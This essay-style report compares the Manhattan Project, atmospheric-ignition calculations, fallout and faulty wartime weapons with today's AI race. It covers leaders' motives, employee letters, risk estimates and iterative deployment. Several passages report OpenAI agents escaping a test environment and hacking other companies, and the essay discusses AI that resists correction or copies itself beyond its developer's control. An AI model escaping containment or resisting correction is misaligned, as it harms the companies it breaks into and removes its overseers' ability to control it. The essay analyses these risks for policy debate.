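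A rival doesn't always make people more willing to accept risk. Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* reports that in April 2026 most American voters polled preferred stricter rules for AI even if China might take the lead. People may see a foreign weapon as a reason to build their own without seeing a foreign chatbot as a reason to accept a less safe one at home. In a pilot study with 42 participants, *Conflict scenarios may increase cooperation estimates*, a story about a conflict over AI raised the average estimate of the chance that the United States and China would agree on a lasting pause from 13 to 19 percent. With so few people, that could easily be noise.

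Politicians act as if talk of a race works. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) gives examples of its use to argue against regulation, including Senator Ted Cruz's statement that America should outrace China rather than "saddle AI developers with European-style regulations". The audience that matters may be other officials, and none of these experiments tested them. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* reports that after the release of ChatGPT, a small group in the Biden administration came to believe that human-level AI was close and that whoever built it first would dominate for good. People who believe that have a reason to hurry whether they call the contest a race or a war.

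### A counter-threat

The bomb's builders left accounts of why they went ahead, and one of the earliest dates from before there was a bomb project to join. In March 1940 Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two refugee physicists at Birmingham, wrote a secret memorandum explaining that a fairly small amount of uranium-235 could make a "super-bomb". They thought no material or structure could resist it, and they expected the wind to spread its radioactivity and kill many civilians. The American Nuclear Society's *The Frisch-Peierls memorandum* notes that they thought these civilian deaths might make the bomb unsuitable for Britain to use.

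Frisch and Peierls (1940), in *Frisch-Peierls Memorandum, March 1940*, recommended that Britain start producing an atomic bomb as fast as possible, even if it never meant to attack anyone with it. They reasoned that Germany might be developing the bomb, that no shelter would protect people on a large scale, and that the best reply would be to threaten Germany with a similar bomb.

Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls had no evidence of a German bomb when they wrote their 1940 memorandum. They thought it quite possible that nobody in Germany had yet realised that separating uranium isotopes would make a bomb possible, and they wanted the memorandum kept secret in case a rumour gave a German scientist the idea. The possibility of a German bomb was still enough for them to urge Britain to start work on its own, though Britain was already at war with Germany.

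Heads of AI companies also say that somebody else will build the technology if they don't, and they have much better evidence for it, because they can see their competitors' products on sale. But Frisch and Peierls argued that even a bomb that arrived late could deter the enemy from using the first. An AI company can't prevent an accident with someone else's model by building a dangerous one of its own. It might use its model for defence, for example to find security flaws before attackers do, or its leaders might hope to set an example. Those are reasons to have a good model, but they don't obviously require having it first.

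### Why one man left and the others stayed

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist who came to Los Alamos with the British mission, had doubts about the work throughout. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History describes two main reasons for his departure in late 1944. That March, at dinner in the home of James Chadwick, who led the mission, Rotblat heard Groves say that the bomb's real purpose was to subdue the Soviet Union. Later in the year he learned that Germany had given up on building a bomb, and the Alsos mission was finding the same.

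Leaving caused Rotblat trouble. According to Pugwash History (2009), officials showed Chadwick a thick dossier that made him out to be a spy who planned to parachute into Soviet-held Poland with the secrets of the bomb. Rotblat was not allowed to tell his colleagues why he was going, and his belongings vanished on the train journey home.

He didn't tell the story publicly until 1985, so his account, including what a general said over dinner, is a recollection from four decades later. Wellerstein (2012), in *The “Doubts” of General Groves (1946)*, warns that the story is more complicated than the usual version, in which one man leaves out of pure conviction.

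In the same 1985 article, Rotblat recalled why other scientists with doubts had stayed. Most often they were curious to see whether their calculations were right, and wanted to leave the debate about using the bomb until after the test. Some expected the bomb to save American lives in the war with Japan. Others agreed that the project should have stopped once Germany was out of the race, but feared for their careers. Rotblat thought most of his colleagues had no such scruples and were content to let other people decide.

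Richard Feynman, who worked at Los Alamos as a young physicist, told the BBC late in life that he had joined the project because of the Germans, and that it never occurred to him to reconsider when Germany was defeated. According to CERN Courier, many of the scientists began to fear a postwar arms race as the fear of a German bomb faded, yet few asked whether they should continue.

In Rotblat's account, fear of Germany brought many scientists to the Manhattan Project, but weaker motives, such as curiosity and concern for their careers, were enough to keep them there. Those motives don't depend on a war, and they are common among AI researchers.

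### The same reasons, eighty years apart

Tallarita, a legal scholar, searched Richard Rhodes's history *The Making of the Atomic Bomb* for reasons why people would build something they consider so dangerous. He found several that he also hears from people in AI.

One reason people accept risk in a race is the belief that nobody can stop a discovery. Chadwick said that he realised in the spring of 1941 that a nuclear bomb was inevitable. He began taking sleeping pills and was still taking them every night 28 years later. He went on to lead the British mission to the Manhattan Project. The belief that the bomb was coming anyway both frightened him and gave him a reason to help.

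Even if the belief that AI will surpass people is correct, it may not happen next year, and the order in which developers get there doesn't determine how many tests they run. Developers who are certain it will happen have the same choice about their next release date as those who aren't.

Another reason people accept the risk is that the enemy will build the bomb, which Tallarita illustrates with the Frisch-Peierls memorandum. He also finds that countries want the bomb as a mark of power and resent nuclear powers telling them that only some countries may have it. This helps explain why governments are reluctant to fall behind in AI, but it explains less about companies.

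His last reason is that people can't take a catastrophe seriously even when they accept the argument that it could happen. In 1904 the chemist Frederick Soddy told an audience that whoever controlled atomic energy could destroy the earth, then assured them that this was unlikely. Tallarita similarly admits that he read a book about the dangers of superintelligence in 2015 and has talked about them with his friends ever since, but that they have not meaningfully affected his choices in life.

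He concludes that if superintelligence is possible, people are extremely likely to build it. His evidence is biased toward that conclusion, because a history of how the bomb was made is mostly about people who made it. Lise Meitner, one of the first to explain fission, refused an invitation to work on the bomb. Some AI researchers have surely turned down jobs at frontier companies, and they are just as easy to overlook.

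People can also give similar warnings for different reasons. The two physicists who warned that the enemy would build the bomb had fled the Nazis, had no financial stake in it, and were writing for a few officials who would keep their memorandum secret. When the head of an AI company publicly gives a similar warning about rivals, customers, regulators and investors are listening.

### What AI's leaders say about their motives

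Dario Amodei of Anthropic has repeatedly named authoritarian governments as a reason not to fall behind. In July 2026, while setting out Anthropic's position on models that anyone can download, he warned that such governments might build models more powerful than American ones (Willison, 2026). He also called for a crackdown on large-scale distillation. The warning and the request may well be sincere, but stopping other companies from copying Claude would also protect Anthropic's revenue, which would give him a reason to ask for it even if he had no interest in geopolitics.

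Such statements call for caution. People seldom say that they are doing something dangerous for money, so profit is a more common motive than people admit. The belief that "a worse person would do it otherwise" is also flattering, because it lets the speaker see themselves as a protection against the danger rather than a source of it. Rivals can all believe this about each other, though it can't be true of them all.

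We can test a stated motive by seeing what people do when it no longer applies. The Manhattan Project failed this test when work continued after the German threat faded in late 1944. No AI leader has faced the same test, because their rivals are still there. But anyone who hurries only because of rivals should welcome a rule that slows everyone equally, and Amodei has proposed one for American companies. This is some evidence that he means what he says, although the proposal requires little of him until Congress acts on it.

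Another check is to compare what a company tells different audiences. Anthropic told investors, in a filing where a false statement could bring a lawsuit, that it must expand revenue rapidly to meet its commitments. This gives it a less noble reason to race, which would remain even if China fell far behind. The warnings about China may still be true.

Sam Altman of OpenAI changed his tone after an accident. On 21 July 2026 OpenAI revealed that its agents had escaped from a test environment and hacked into at least two other companies. In Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), Altman calls it the first security breach he had felt "viscerally" and says it forced OpenAI to pause its training. He later said that AI development might have to be paced to give society time to adapt. He had known for years, as an argument, that AI could be dangerous.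 His reaction fits Tallarita's point about catastrophes that people accept in theory, and it resembles what happened at Los Alamos, where the scientists gave up working by hand only after a second death.

### What employees have been able to change

A week after OpenAI's disclosure, staff at the leading AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) counted 1,134 signatories on the first day, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and smaller companies. A day later there were more than 1,200, according to Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026), and the total eventually reached at least 1,324. Scientists at Los Alamos could not have published a comparable statement, since Rotblat could not even explain himself to his colleagues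 there.

The signatories asked the American government to help build the tools for a slowdown, in case it becomes necessary, without calling for one. The request is modest, but it addresses the reason the companies give for not slowing down alone. If each company could verify that the others had slowed, none could use the excuse that a rival might be continuing in secret.

It's hard to read the letter as employees pressuring their leaders, because Amodei and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, both signed it. OpenAI's own statement, reproduced in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, says that the world may need to slow AI down "at some point in the future". Staff and employers were asking for much the same thing, and neither had to change what they were doing immediately. Since then, many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic have reportedly come to doubt that their companies'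 strongest unreleased models can be released safely.

Staff opposition to management has had mixed results. In 2018 thousands of Google employees protested against a Pentagon contract to analyse drone footage, and some resigned. Google let the contract lapse and promised not to develop AI for weapons, but withdrew that promise in 2025. That year Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI each accepted a Pentagon contract for AI work worth up to $200 million. When the Pentagon turned against Anthropic in early 2026, nearly a thousand people at Google and OpenAI signed a letter urging their employers not to loosen their limits on military use. TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* notes that both companies were reportedly negotiating to accept the arrangement that Anthropic had refused.

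Employees have had more success in securing their own freedom to speak. Until 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to promise never to criticise it, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. The company dropped the demand within days of it becoming public. Without that change, outsiders would learn much less from resignations such as Jacob Coxon's.

OpenAI's staff brought Altman back in 2023 by threatening to leave. This shows that employees have the power to stop a company, since it can't train a model without them, but they have not yet used that power to delay a release.

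Researchers who leave an AI company can add a competitor to the race by founding their own, which Rotblat could not have done when he left the bomb project. He went home to Liverpool and turned to medical physics, and the project went on without him. Amodei and several colleagues left OpenAI, partly over how it handled safety, and founded Anthropic. Ilya Sutskever, who signed "Pacing the Frontier", left OpenAI in 2024 and founded Safe Superintelligence. Researchers with a conscience and a good reputation can raise billions to do the work more carefully somewhere else.

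## Estimates and records of harm: local damage and global risk

The contrast between local harm in wartime and global harm from AI is only partly right. If a careless AI company's accident can hurt everyone, founding a more careful rival does little for public safety. The harm from wartime accidents was local. Trinity's worst fallout landed on a strip of New Mexico, and the accidents that killed Daghlian and Slotin happened in one laboratory. But the bomb's designers worried about destroying the world three years before they had a bomb to test, and weapons tests after the war spread radioactive material over the whole planet.

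### Whether a bomb could ignite the air

In July 1942 Oppenheimer met a small group of theorists at Berkeley to work out the physics of an atomic bomb. According to *The earliest DT nuclear fusion discoveries* (2023), they included Edward Teller, Hans Bethe and Emil Konopinski. Teller was already interested in a hydrogen bomb, in which the heat of an atomic explosion would make light nuclei fuse and release more energy. He asked whether the explosion might also fuse nuclei in the air, which is mostly nitrogen. Fusing nitrogen nuclei would heat the air around them, and if that heat made enough other nuclei fuse, the reaction would spread through the whole atmosphere.

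In a 1991 interview transcribed in Horgan's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, Bethe recalled that Oppenheimer called the reaction "a terrible possibility" and went to tell Arthur Compton, who ran the project's Chicago laboratory. Bethe worked on the problem and found the reaction "just incredibly unlikely", and he thought Teller soon agreed. Compton was harder to reassure. Wiescher and Langanke (2024), in *Manhattan Project astrophysics*, recount that he and Oppenheimer discussed it at Compton's holiday home on a Michigan lake and concluded that they needed more experiments.

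Konopinski, Teller and Cloyd Marvin set out the calculation in a classified Los Alamos report, LA-602. They finished it in August 1946, a year after Trinity, so the report can't have reassured people before the test, though Bethe said Konopinski had done the work by then.

The calculation compares two rates at each temperature. *P* is the energy that fusing nitrogen adds to the hot air every second, and *L* is the energy that the air loses every second as its electrons give off X-rays, which escape because air is transparent to them. The fire can spread only if *P* is greater than *L*. The report's safety factor is *L*/*P*, so a value above 1 means the fire cannot spread.

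Nobody had measured how often nitrogen nuclei fuse, so the three physicists made worst-case assumptions: nuclei fused whenever they touched, and every fusion released 17.7 million electronvolts, the most it could. The safety factor still stayed above 1 at every temperature. It fell to about 1.6, close to the limit, at a little over 100 billion degrees, but no bomb could make the air that hot. In the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, Bethe (1946) put the air around an atomic bomb at roughly a million degrees. A bomb would need a volume of more than 1,000 cubic metres to reach the dangerous range, according to the passage of LA-602 quoted in Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*. The hot region would then be so large that X-rays would hit electrons on their way out and carry off even more energy.

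Bethe's article also cited the stars as evidence that a bomb would not ignite the air or the sea. The centres of ordinary stars are about 20 times as hot as the air around a bomb, and they contain the same elements as air and water. If those elements could burn explosively at such temperatures, the stars would already have used them up, but the sun would need millions of years to consume its carbon. Bethe admitted that astronomers' figures for the inside of a star were theoretical, so he treated this only as supporting evidence.

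In the early 1950s, physicists at Oak Ridge built an accelerator to measure the missing fusion rates, which were lower than LA-602 had assumed. Alexander Zucker, who worked on the measurements, recalled that for security reasons nobody told him directly what they were for.

Bethe sounded surer as the years passed. According to *Time*, he told a Senate committee just after the war that ignition seemed "extremely unlikely". In 1976 he wrote that it was "simply impossible", and he told Horgan that he had felt completely certain at Trinity. James Conant, one of the project's senior administrators, was not completely certain at the test. When the flash lasted longer than he expected, he first thought the atmosphere had caught fire.

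### Three in a million

In 1959 the novelist Pearl Buck published an interview with Compton in *The American Weekly*. By her account, Compton had decided to stop the project if the chance of vaporising the earth was more than about three in a million, and the calculated chance was slightly lower.

Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, could not find any calculation that would produce the figure. LA-602 gives no probability. It concludes that a spreading reaction was unreasonable to expect, but adds that the argument is complicated, lacks a good experimental basis and needs more work. In 2000 Kent asked Bethe about the figure through a colleague, and Bethe suggested that Compton had made it up "off the top of his head" and that it was far too large. Bethe had earlier written that Buck misunderstood Compton completely. But Compton lived for three years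 after Buck's article and apparently never corrected it, so Kent thinks he probably did give the figure. Horgan's later article reports it as one in three million, which is nine times smaller.

We can learn what risk someone would have accepted even from an invented number. About 2.3 billion people were alive in 1945, so a three-in-a-million risk of killing everyone means about 7,000 expected deaths. The war was killing more people than that on an average day, and a planner who counted only expected deaths might have accepted the risk to end the war a day sooner. Kent objects that this count omits everyone who would have lived later. Even without them, he calculates that ordinary rules for protecting the public from radiation would allow a yearly risk of at most about 10⁻¹⁵, roughly three billion times smaller than Compton's limit. In 1942 a few physicists decided among themselves what risk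 was acceptable and whether their work met that limit. Kent wants society to agree on limits before an experiment is proposed, and people with no stake in the experiment to judge whether it meets them.

### Fallout that reached everyone

LA-602 ended with a less famous warning that even a reaction that died out within a few hundred metres might contaminate the atmosphere badly enough to cause a worldwide catastrophe. Los Alamos took contamination seriously as a separate question, and *Radioactive Pollution of the Earth's Atmosphere* (Reines, 1947) estimated how many ordinary atomic bombs it would take to contaminate the atmosphere that badly.

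In 1945 Kodak found spots on X-ray film that it had not yet sold. One of its physicists traced them to cardboard from a mill in Indiana, about a thousand miles from the Trinity test in New Mexico. Fallout from the test had got into the river water that the mill used. In September 1949 an American plane flying between Japan and Alaska caught radioactive dust on a paper filter, which is how the US government learned of the first Soviet bomb.

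The hydrogen bomb made fallout an international problem. On 1 March 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb, code-named Castle Bravo, at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. Its designers expected a yield of 6 megatons, but the actual yield was 15 (Nielsen, 2026, *Which Future?*). They had wrongly assumed that lithium-7, which made up most of the lithium in the fuel, would not take part in the reaction. Fallout landed on islanders, American servicemen and the 23 crew of a Japanese fishing boat, one of whom died that September. *Experiment in Annihilation*, a critical account from 1954, treats fogged film and radioactive rain after earlier tests as warning signs. It also says the explosion broke the secrecy around the American hydrogen bomb programme. Joseph Rotblat, by then a medical physicist in London, used Japanese measurements of the ash to work out that most of the bomb's energy had come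 from splitting uranium, which explained why it produced so much fallout.

Foreign governments now had a reason to object. Within weeks, India's prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, called for a halt to testing. American parents worried about strontium-90, a fission product that the body treats like calcium, so that it passes from grass to milk to children's bones. Scientists and volunteers in St Louis measured it in baby teeth and found about 50 times as much in children born in 1963 as in those born in 1950. Wiescher and Langanke describe how neutrons from the explosions also turned nitrogen into radioactive carbon, doubling the atmosphere's share of it by the 1960s.

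The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed a treaty in August 1963 that banned nuclear tests in the air, in space and under water. Concern about fallout was one of several causes. Another was the Cuban missile crisis, which had frightened both superpowers the year before. Fallout also helped make the ban practical, because any country with air filters could detect a violation. The treaty greatly reduced the global danger from fallout but hardly slowed the arms race. The negotiators could not agree on how to inspect underground tests, so they left them out, and the two superpowers went on to carry out more than a thousand of them.

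The danger to most people was small. The United Nations estimates that the average dose from the tests peaked in 1963 at about a twentieth of what people receive from natural sources. The worst harm stayed close to the test sites. The wartime programme did mostly local harm, and the one global danger it raised turned out to be impossible. Its peacetime successors did harm that was spread thinly across the world. The most serious global danger from the bomb is still nuclear war, which Bethe already considered far more likely in 1946 than a bomb igniting the ocean.

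### Harms on record

The recorded harms from AI so far resemble the local damage at Hot Canyon more than a global catastrophe. In *The AI Risk Spectrum*, Grey and Segerie (2025) cite the AI Incident Database, a public collection of more than 1,000 cases in which AI systems caused harm or nearly did. The cases include self-driving car crashes, biased hiring and leaks of personal data, and most affected particular people or communities. The database depends on what people report, so it can't be used to calculate how often such harms occur. No recorded harm from AI comes close to what Grey and Segerie would call a catastrophe, which affects about a tenth of the world's population.

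A scare in October 2026 came closer to showing how a danger could be worldwide. An estimated 70 percent of websites use the programming language PHP. On 21 October its developers released emergency fixes for two critical flaws, which security researchers had found with the help of OpenAI's and Google's models, according to The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (2026). Word leaked early, and many people feared that attackers would use AI to exploit the flaws before websites could install the fixes. The BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their sites, as TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026) recounts.

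SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* (2026) found no reports of mass exploitation in the first few days, although by 26 October attackers had broken into decoy servers that a researcher had left unprotected. Website owners may have acted in time, or attackers may have been slower than people feared. Some attackers may also have broken in unnoticed.

The discovery of these flaws in PHP is good evidence that a single discovery can expose most of the web at once, whereas none could have exposed most of the world's factories in 1945. The shared software also helped defenders, because one set of fixes worked everywhere. AI did not create the flaws, and the researchers who used it to find them were trying to help.

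### How one failure could spread

Each bomb has to be built separately, but an AI model can be copied in minutes, and every copy has the same faults. Suppose 1,000 hospitals each use a different system, and each system has a 1 percent chance of failing on a given day. About ten hospitals will have trouble that day, and the others can take their patients. If all 1,000 use the same model, and it has a 1 percent chance each day of a fault that stops every copy, then on 99 days out of 100 nothing happens, and on the other day every hospital fails together. The average is still ten failures a day, so a regulator who looked only at averages would miss the difference.

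Shared suppliers create this risk even when customers have never heard of them. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, grounding flights and delaying operations in hospitals. The company withdrew the update after 78 minutes. AI companies are becoming suppliers of this kind. In *Load-Bearing*, Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) warn that American critical infrastructure is adopting AI faster than anyone can put safeguards in place. Companies can correct a model they run on their own computers, but they can't recall one that people have downloaded.

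Loss of control would be worse, because the system might resist correction. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, count loss of control as a third danger of a race between the United States and China, alongside losing to the rival and starting a war. Past arms races had the other two dangers. A system much more capable than people, and able to copy itself to computers in many countries, would threaten the country that built it as much as its rival. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents got out of a test environment and broke into other companies, but OpenAI regained control of them. Researchers can only forecast whether a much stronger system could stay beyond its developer's control.

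### What experts estimate

The largest body of opinion comes from a 2023 survey of AI researchers, 1,321 of whom estimated the chance that AI will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power. Kauk (2026) reports in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* that the median estimate was 5 percent, but a minority with very high estimates pulled the average up to 16.2 percent. The question did not specify a time frame, and the answers are three years old.

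*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a three-round Delphi study of 272 experts, conducted in late 2025. The experts gave anonymous ratings with reasons, and could revise their ratings after reading one another's reasons. The study covered 24 kinds of risk up to 2030, and each expert rated the severity of those they knew about. For 18 of the 24, the average probability of a catastrophe was at least 10 percent if companies and governments took no new precautions. For competition between developers, the average was 16.6 percent, falling to about 7 percent with cost-effective precautions.

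These numbers are less alarming than they sound because the panel defined catastrophe fairly broadly: more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to things like democracy. One bad hurricane can cost $100 billion. Saeri and colleagues compare their results with those of forecasting tournaments whose questions concerned roughly 800 million deaths and whose figures were far lower.

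| Who answered | What they estimated | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1,321 AI researchers | Extinction or similar, no deadline | Median 5%; middle 90% of answers from 0 to 70% |
| Delphi panel | Catastrophe from AI's dangerous capabilities by 2030, no new precautions | Average 21.5%; 95% interval 16.9 to 26.4% |
| Forecasting tournaments | About 800 million deaths by 2030 | 0.01 to 0.35% |
| 241 language models | Same question as the researchers | Median 10%; middle 90% of answers from 3.5 to 15.8% |

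The panel's narrow interval measures the uncertainty in the panel's average and is little guide to how likely a catastrophe is. The language models' answers are even closer together. Kauk, who questioned the models, thinks their answers probably repeat what people have written, including the surveys, so the agreement adds almost no evidence.

Estimates depend heavily on who is asked. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the audience at a public event at Harvard gave a median answer of around 50 percent to a similar question, ten times the researchers'. People who go to a talk about AI risk are presumably more worried than most. Estimates also depend on wording. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) cites questions about timing in which two descriptions of roughly the same achievement produced median dates more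 than 69 years apart.

More facts might not make the estimates converge. *Why They Disagree* (2025) attributes about 40 percent of disputes about extinction from AI to differences over causal models, meaning how one event would lead to another, and only 19 percent to differences over facts. For example, two people can agree about everything a model has done and still disagree about whether its successor would seek power.

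### A calculation that nobody can do yet

The physicist Max Tegmark wants AI companies to calculate the "Compton constant", the probability of losing control of superintelligence, much as the atomic bomb's designers calculated the risk of igniting the atmosphere. He said that it was "not enough to say 'we feel good about it'", according to PC Gamer's *AI experts are calling for safety calculations akin to Compton's A-bomb tests*. His own estimate for a highly advanced AI was 90 percent, according to The Guardian's *AI firms warned to calculate threat of super intelligence* (2025).

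A group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology studied how well weaker models could supervise stronger ones in simple games. When the gap in ability was large, supervision worked in 9 to 52 percent of cases, depending on the game. Such experiments are useful, but nobody knows which game, if any, resembles controlling a superintelligence. Physicists studying whether a nuclear explosion could ignite the atmosphere knew which two rates to compare, and they got the same answer even when they exaggerated the unknown one. AI researchers have no accepted theory for deciding what to compare or which assumption would be the worst case.

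The median researcher's 5 percent is more than 16,000 times Compton's limit. The comparison is shaky because the 5 percent is a median opinion and Compton's limit was probably a guess. But physicists were eventually able to rule out the disaster Compton was considering, which AI researchers can't yet do for the one they fear.

The designers of Castle Bravo had nine more years of experience than the Trinity team, yet they underestimated its yield by a factor of 2.5 because they left out a reaction. The calculation that a bomb would not ignite the atmosphere could tolerate that kind of error because its margin at real bomb temperatures was enormous, but nobody can point to a similar margin in AI.

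### Institutions and resilience

Some researchers think these estimates put too much weight on the technology. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect models to keep improving quickly and to transform society. But they argue that the speed of human and organisational change will determine how fast the effects arrive. Even if AI designs a drug in an afternoon, for instance, patients still have to wait for clinical trials. Narayanan and Kapoor made a similar case a year earlier in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, which compares AI with electricity and the internet.

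They also expect powerful models to remain widely available, so they don't want safety to depend on every model behaving well. They call for many kinds of defence and think the most neglected is resilience, society's ability to absorb a failure and recover. On this view, whether an AI accident becomes global depends partly on whether hospitals keep paper backups and websites install fixes promptly. The PHP scare supports this view, since site owners could block access for a few days while they fixed the flaw.

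The PHP case also shows a limit to the argument about slow change. PHP had spread across the web over three decades, so an attacker would not have had to wait for adoption. Harm can spread through systems already in place much faster than the benefits of a new drug can. Resilience would help with nearly everything in the incident database and with many of the Delphi panel's catastrophes, but hardly at all with extinction, because recovery requires survivors.

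### Who is afraid, and who pays

A global danger also threatens the people who create it, which ought to make them careful. Compton reportedly told Buck it would be "better to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending humanity. If so, this danger outweighed even survival pressure for him. Hitler seems to have felt something similar. His armaments minister, Albert Speer, recalled in a memoir quoted by Inside Science that Hitler was "plainly not delighted" by the idea that a chain reaction might turn the earth into a star. But Germany gave up on the bomb mainly for practical reasons.

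A chief executive's fear for his own life is a weak safeguard against small risks of global disaster, because a disaster that would kill eight billion people frightens him little more than one that would kill only him and his family. American regulators value preventing one expected death at about $13 million, based largely on the extra pay people want for dangerous jobs. At that rate, avoiding a one-in-a-thousand chance of death is worth $13,000 to the person facing it. Even if the executive values his life a hundred times as highly, the figure is only $1.3 million, far less than the profit from an early release. The expected loss to everyone else is eight million lives. Self-interest should therefore hold him back if he thinks the risk is 10 percent, because hardly any sum would compensate him, but not if he thinks it is 0.1 percent.

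Some AI leaders do give figures in the higher range. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) quotes Dario Amodei's estimate of a 10 to 25 percent chance that something goes catastrophically wrong for civilisation. Elon Musk has called AI a fundamental risk to civilisation. Both men run companies that build it. Musk has indicated that he takes part because AI would be developed without him anyway. If he is right, stopping would barely reduce his own danger.

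The people in charge are not the most exposed to smaller disasters. The experts in Saeri and colleagues' study rated AI users and the general public as the most vulnerable to nearly all the risks, and general-purpose developers as only moderately to highly vulnerable, yet they assigned most of the responsibility for prevention to those developers and governments. In *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, Carpenter (2026) proposes that the American government require insurers to price severe AI risks, as it has done for hypothetical terrorist attacks. Premiums would make companies pay for some of the public's potential losses before a disaster happened, although insurance could not compensate anyone for human extinction.

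On balance, the record is evidence against relying on fear to restrain developers. The bomb's designers took seriously the possibility that it would ignite the atmosphere and kill them all, but checking took only a few calculations, and they never had to give up the bomb. Fallout contaminated the milk that officials' own children drank, yet the United States and the Soviet Union kept testing in the atmosphere until late 1962, 17 years after Trinity, and France and China continued even after the 1963 test ban treaty. AI leaders have asked for rules that would bind everyone, and OpenAI paused training after its agents escaped, but no leading company has stayed out of the race because of the danger.

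Pressure from abroad has a better record, though it worked slowly. The test ban came nine years after Bravo, and it took protests, a missile crisis and a way to detect violations. Other countries have as much at stake in an AI that escapes human control as they had in fallout. Rendall and colleagues see no sign yet that China is determined to race to superintelligence, and they urge the United States to cooperate on safety and avoid provoking China. But governments could check for a secret bomb test by sending up a plane with a paper filter to collect radioactive debris, and they have no comparable way to find out what a company abroad is training.

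## Release and incident records: whether rapid iteration makes AI safer

OpenAI releases its models early and often, a practice it calls iterative deployment. It argues that people will misuse and break a model in ways no laboratory can foresee, so a company should discover these problems while its models are still weak enough for the failures to be small. The atomic bomb's designers ran only one test before Hiroshima, so they could not learn from a series of small failures in this way.

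Most wartime weapons were different. American factories made about 13,000 Mark 14 torpedoes and nearly 4,000 B-29 bombers. The designers of these weapons had plenty of failures to learn from but still learned slowly, for reasons that also matter to AI companies.

### A torpedo with three faults

The Mark 14 was the standard torpedo of American submarines in the Second World War. Navy engineers at Newport, Rhode Island, fitted it with the secret Mark 6 exploder, which was supposed to sense a ship's magnetic field and set off the warhead beneath the hull, where it would do the most damage. It also had an ordinary firing pin for direct hits. Torpedoes cost about $10,000 each and budgets were tight, so the Navy tested an early version of the magnetic exploder on a real target only twice, in 1926, and one of the two shots failed.

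From December 1941, submarine captains watched their torpedoes pass under ships, explode too early, or hit the side without exploding. The torpedo had three serious faults, each of which hid the next, but the Bureau of Ordnance, which was responsible for the weapon, tended to blame the captains' aim.

The US Navy's Mark 14 torpedo ran about 10 feet deeper than its setting, so many shots passed under their targets. In June 1942 submariners in Western Australia proved this by firing torpedoes through a fishing net and measuring the depth of the holes. The Bureau of Ordnance criticised their method but accepted the result in August. Once captains allowed for the error, their torpedoes came closer to the target, which revealed that the magnetic exploder often went off too soon. Admiral Chester Nimitz ordered his submarines to switch it off in June 1943. The firing pin was still faulty and tended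 to jam in a square hit, which was the kind captains tried hardest to make.

The following month the submarine *Tinosa* crippled a large Japanese tanker, moved into an ideal position and fired nine torpedoes at it, one after another, but none exploded. Navy staff in Hawaii then fired torpedoes at a cliff and dropped others from a crane onto a steel plate. About seven in ten of those that landed squarely on the plate failed. Workshops at Pearl Harbor made a lighter firing pin, and submarines took it to sea that autumn, some 21 months after the United States entered the war.

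The Navy designed the Mark 14 torpedo in peacetime, so haste had little to do with its problems. They came from thrift, secrecy and a department that judged complaints about its own work. The Mark 14 is therefore weak evidence that speed harms safety, but good evidence that people can use a product constantly without learning what is wrong with it. Captains could see that a shot had failed but not why, and they couldn't examine the torpedo because it had sunk.

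### A bomber rebuilt after it left the factory

The B-29 was a rush job. The Army ordered 250 of them in September 1941, a year before the first one flew, and the programme eventually cost about $3 billion, more than the atomic bomb. Its new engines overheated and caught fire. In February 1943 a fire brought down the second prototype in Seattle, killing all 11 people aboard and about 20 on the ground.

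Engineers ordered changes to the B-29 faster than the assembly lines could absorb them. The factories therefore finished each bomber to an outdated design, and pilots flew it to a modification centre, where mechanics took parts of it apart to make the changes. By the end of 1943 the Army had almost 100 B-29s, of which about 15 were fit to fly. General Henry Arnold went to Kansas in March 1944 expecting to send the first group overseas and found none ready. In what became known as the Battle of Kansas, workers rebuilt the aircraft outdoors in the snow and had about 150 ready by mid-April, though B-29 engines were still catching fire when the war ended.

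A product can be revised constantly and still stay dangerous. Suppose each new version adds *a* serious faults, and the makers find and fix a share *f* of all existing faults before the next version. The number of faults in use then settles at *a*/*f*. With 10 new faults per version and half of all faults fixed each time, it settles at 20. If the makers release twice as often and have time to fix only a quarter, it rises to 40. But if the more frequent versions are also smaller, so that each adds only 5 faults, it stays at 20. Frequent releases don't make a product safer by themselves, but they help if each change is small enough for people to find most of its faults before the next one.

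### What iteration needs

The torpedo and the bomber suggest five conditions for learning from failure:

1. The failure is visible. Someone notices it and tells people who can act on it.
2. The failure is traceable. Engineers can work out what caused it, which is where the Navy lost most of its 21 months.
3. The failure is survivable. The people it affects, and the organisation that has to learn from it, are still there afterwards.
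4. The release is reversible. The maker can withdraw the faulty version or repair every copy.
5. There is time to apply the lesson before the next version ships.

AI companies have a big advantage in seeing failures, at least the common ones. A fault that appears once in a million conversations has a 99 percent chance of escaping 10,000 tests, but in a product that handles 100 million conversations a day, it will occur about 100 times on the first day. Laboratory testing can't match that scale, which is the best argument for iterative deployment.

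### Four days in April 2025

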